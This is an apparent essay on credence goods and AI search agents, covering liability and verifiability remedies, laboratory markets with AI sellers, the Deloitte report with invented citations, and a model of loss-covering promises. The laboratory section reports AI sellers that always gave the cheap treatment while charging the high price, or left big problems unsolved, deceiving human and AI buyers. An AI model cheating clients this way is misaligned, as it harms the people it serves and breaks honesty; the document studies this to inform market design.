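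Cheating is common among human experts. In one experiment, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. Economists have considered several remedies:

Liability requires the seller to solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment. In theory, the prices of cheap and expensive treatments then converge, so the seller gains nothing from overtreating.

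**Verifiability** means that the buyer can see which service the seller provided, even without knowing whether it was the right one. This rules out overcharging. A log of the pages a search agent opened would make its work verifiable in this sense.

Separating advice from sale removes the adviser's motive to recommend more. When US doctors who were not radiologists bought MRI scanners and could bill for the scans, they ordered many more scans. An equivalent rule for search agents would bar whoever answers the question from earning money on what the answer recommends. It would also be wise to buy the verifier and the agent from different companies.

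**Reputation** works if customers eventually learn who served them badly, which is the very thing that buyers of credence goods rarely learn.

**Second opinions** cost the buyer another diagnosis. With search agents they are cheap, but a second agent often shares the first one's errors.

Theory predicts that either liability or verifiability should be enough to make a market for credence goods work. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested this with 936 participants and found that liability was crucial and that verifiability had a minor effect at best. Letting sellers build a reputation also had little influence.

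### AI sellers in the laboratory

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, repeated the experiment with AI sellers. Four sellers compete for four buyers, each of whom has a big or a small problem with equal probability. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the buyer. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A buyer who stays away gets 1.6. The AI sellers were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructed to maximise their own earnings, and the buyers were people playing for real money. The table shows each market's income as a share of the highest possible income.

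| Sellers | No rules | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 39% | 84% |

Without rules, 66% of buyers approached a human seller, but only 44% to 50% approached an AI seller. Buyers were right to be wary of the AI, which always chose the cheap treatment and charged the high price, while most human sellers were honest. With liability, the difference in participation disappeared, but AI sellers kept more of the gains. Buyers earned 7.6 per group of four with AI sellers, compared with 10.1 with human sellers.

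One variation worked almost as well as liability. People in the seller's role could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its goal, such as earning the most for themselves or creating the largest total gain for both sides. When buyers could see the goal, the market without rules reached 74% of its possible income, compared with 52% when they couldn't. The share of buyers who chose a self-interested AI fell from 53% to 11%. This result is hard to carry over to commercial agents because the goal displayed in the experiment was certain to be the real one, while users cannot check a developer's statement that its agent serves only them.

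*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.1, for both buyers and sellers. In single rounds without rules, no AI buyer approached a seller unless the sellers had instructions to maximise the joint gain. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all buyers came back, but the self-interested sellers kept undertreating almost every customer with a big problem. The AI buyers looked at prices and largely ignored what a seller stood to gain by cheating.

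Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds didn't reliably help them. When the sellers were self-interested, it cut buyers' earnings from $160 to $55 per market, which was less than the $102 they would have earned by staying out. It raised their earnings from $103 to $184 when the sellers had no stated goal. An importer who sends one agent to buy answers from another should therefore not assume that the buying agent will notice when it gets poor service.

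The AI sellers in these experimental games always know the right treatment, so the games measure dishonesty, whereas a search agent that reads an outdated page is mistaken. Liability also works perfectly in the laboratory because the rules prevent a liable seller from leaving a problem unsolved. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to discover the failure and prove it before liability can take effect.

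### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The 234-page report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025).

Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed the errors and alerted the media. DEWR has since released a journalist's enquiry containing a welfare academic's list of errors, which begins with a book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Someone who knows the field could tell that she never wrote it, and anyone else could have found out from a library catalogue.

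In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) explained how the errors had arisen. DEWR had agreed to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, the team also used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, but Deloitte mentioned no consent for this in the letter. Staff trained to check AI output against its sources reviewed the output but missed some of the errors. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) admitted in a letter of apology to DEWR that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

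The coverage of the invented references also contained an error. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* describes the court case as fabricated, but only the quotation was false. The September letter gives the case's file number.

The department had trusted Deloitte partly because of its record, much of which came from reports written without generative AI. The firm's process had since changed, so its record was out of date in a way the client could hardly see. A reader who found an invented book in a footnote had reason to doubt the rest of the report, including the analysis of the system's 370 rules, which outsiders could not check in a library. According to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI*, the government said the corrections did not affect the recommendations. That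 may well be true, but the false references had passed the firm's review, and that review was a large part of the reason to believe the recommendations.

The consequences came mostly through the contract. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of the A$439,000 fee, but argued in its September letter that the errors did not have the material adverse impact described in the contract's "Significant Events" clause. A corrected report appeared on 3 October. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the web page that carries the report, lists further corrections on 3 February 2026, seven months after the original. Deloitte's letters also carry a notice that a scheme under Australia's professional standards laws limits its liability, which caps what clients can recover.

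### What a promise to pay is worth

A refund returns only what the client paid, which may be much less than the loss. If a search agent's wrong claim leaves an importer's €20,000 shipment stuck in port, refunding a month's subscription does little to help. The importer would want a seller who promises to cover the loss.

Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, calculates how large such a promise has to be. If v is the loss and θ the chance that the client can establish that a failure happened, the client breaks even only if the promised payment L satisfies

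L ≥ v / θ

The chance θ that a reviewer finds a failure falls when the reviewer uses the same AI model as the seller, because the two will miss the same errors. Bauer writes this as θ = θ₀(1 − ξκ), where θ₀ is the chance with an independent reviewer, κ is the share of errors the models have in common, and ξ is the degree to which reviewer and seller rely on the same model. If θ₀ is 85%, a €20,000 loss requires a promise of about €23,500. If the models have all remaining errors in common (κ = 1) and ξ is 0.4, θ falls to 51% and the required promise rises to about €39,200.

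Such promises have two limits. Courts may refuse to enforce a payment far above the actual loss. Bauer puts the enforceable multiple of that loss at roughly one in the United States and around three in England, with a wide range. The seller must also be able to pay, which has become harder because some insurers have excluded damage from generative AI from their business policies since January 2026. In Bauer's model of six kinds of professional work in four legal systems, with ξ at 0.4, a credible promise was possible in 12 of the 24 combinations before these exclusions and in 4 afterwards.

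Bauer runs a compliance firm, and he says he chose the model's parameters rather than estimating them, so the counts are only illustrations. But the point about proof is sound, and it favours claims that evidence from outside the AI can settle. If the registration office confirms in writing that the deadline was before the first sale, the importer can show without a reviewer that the report was wrong.

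For the few claims the shipment depends on, a lawyer's signed advice is still more dependable than the agent's answer, because the lawyer is usually insured against mistakes. Before paying for the advice, the importer should ask whether that insurance covers advice prepared with AI.
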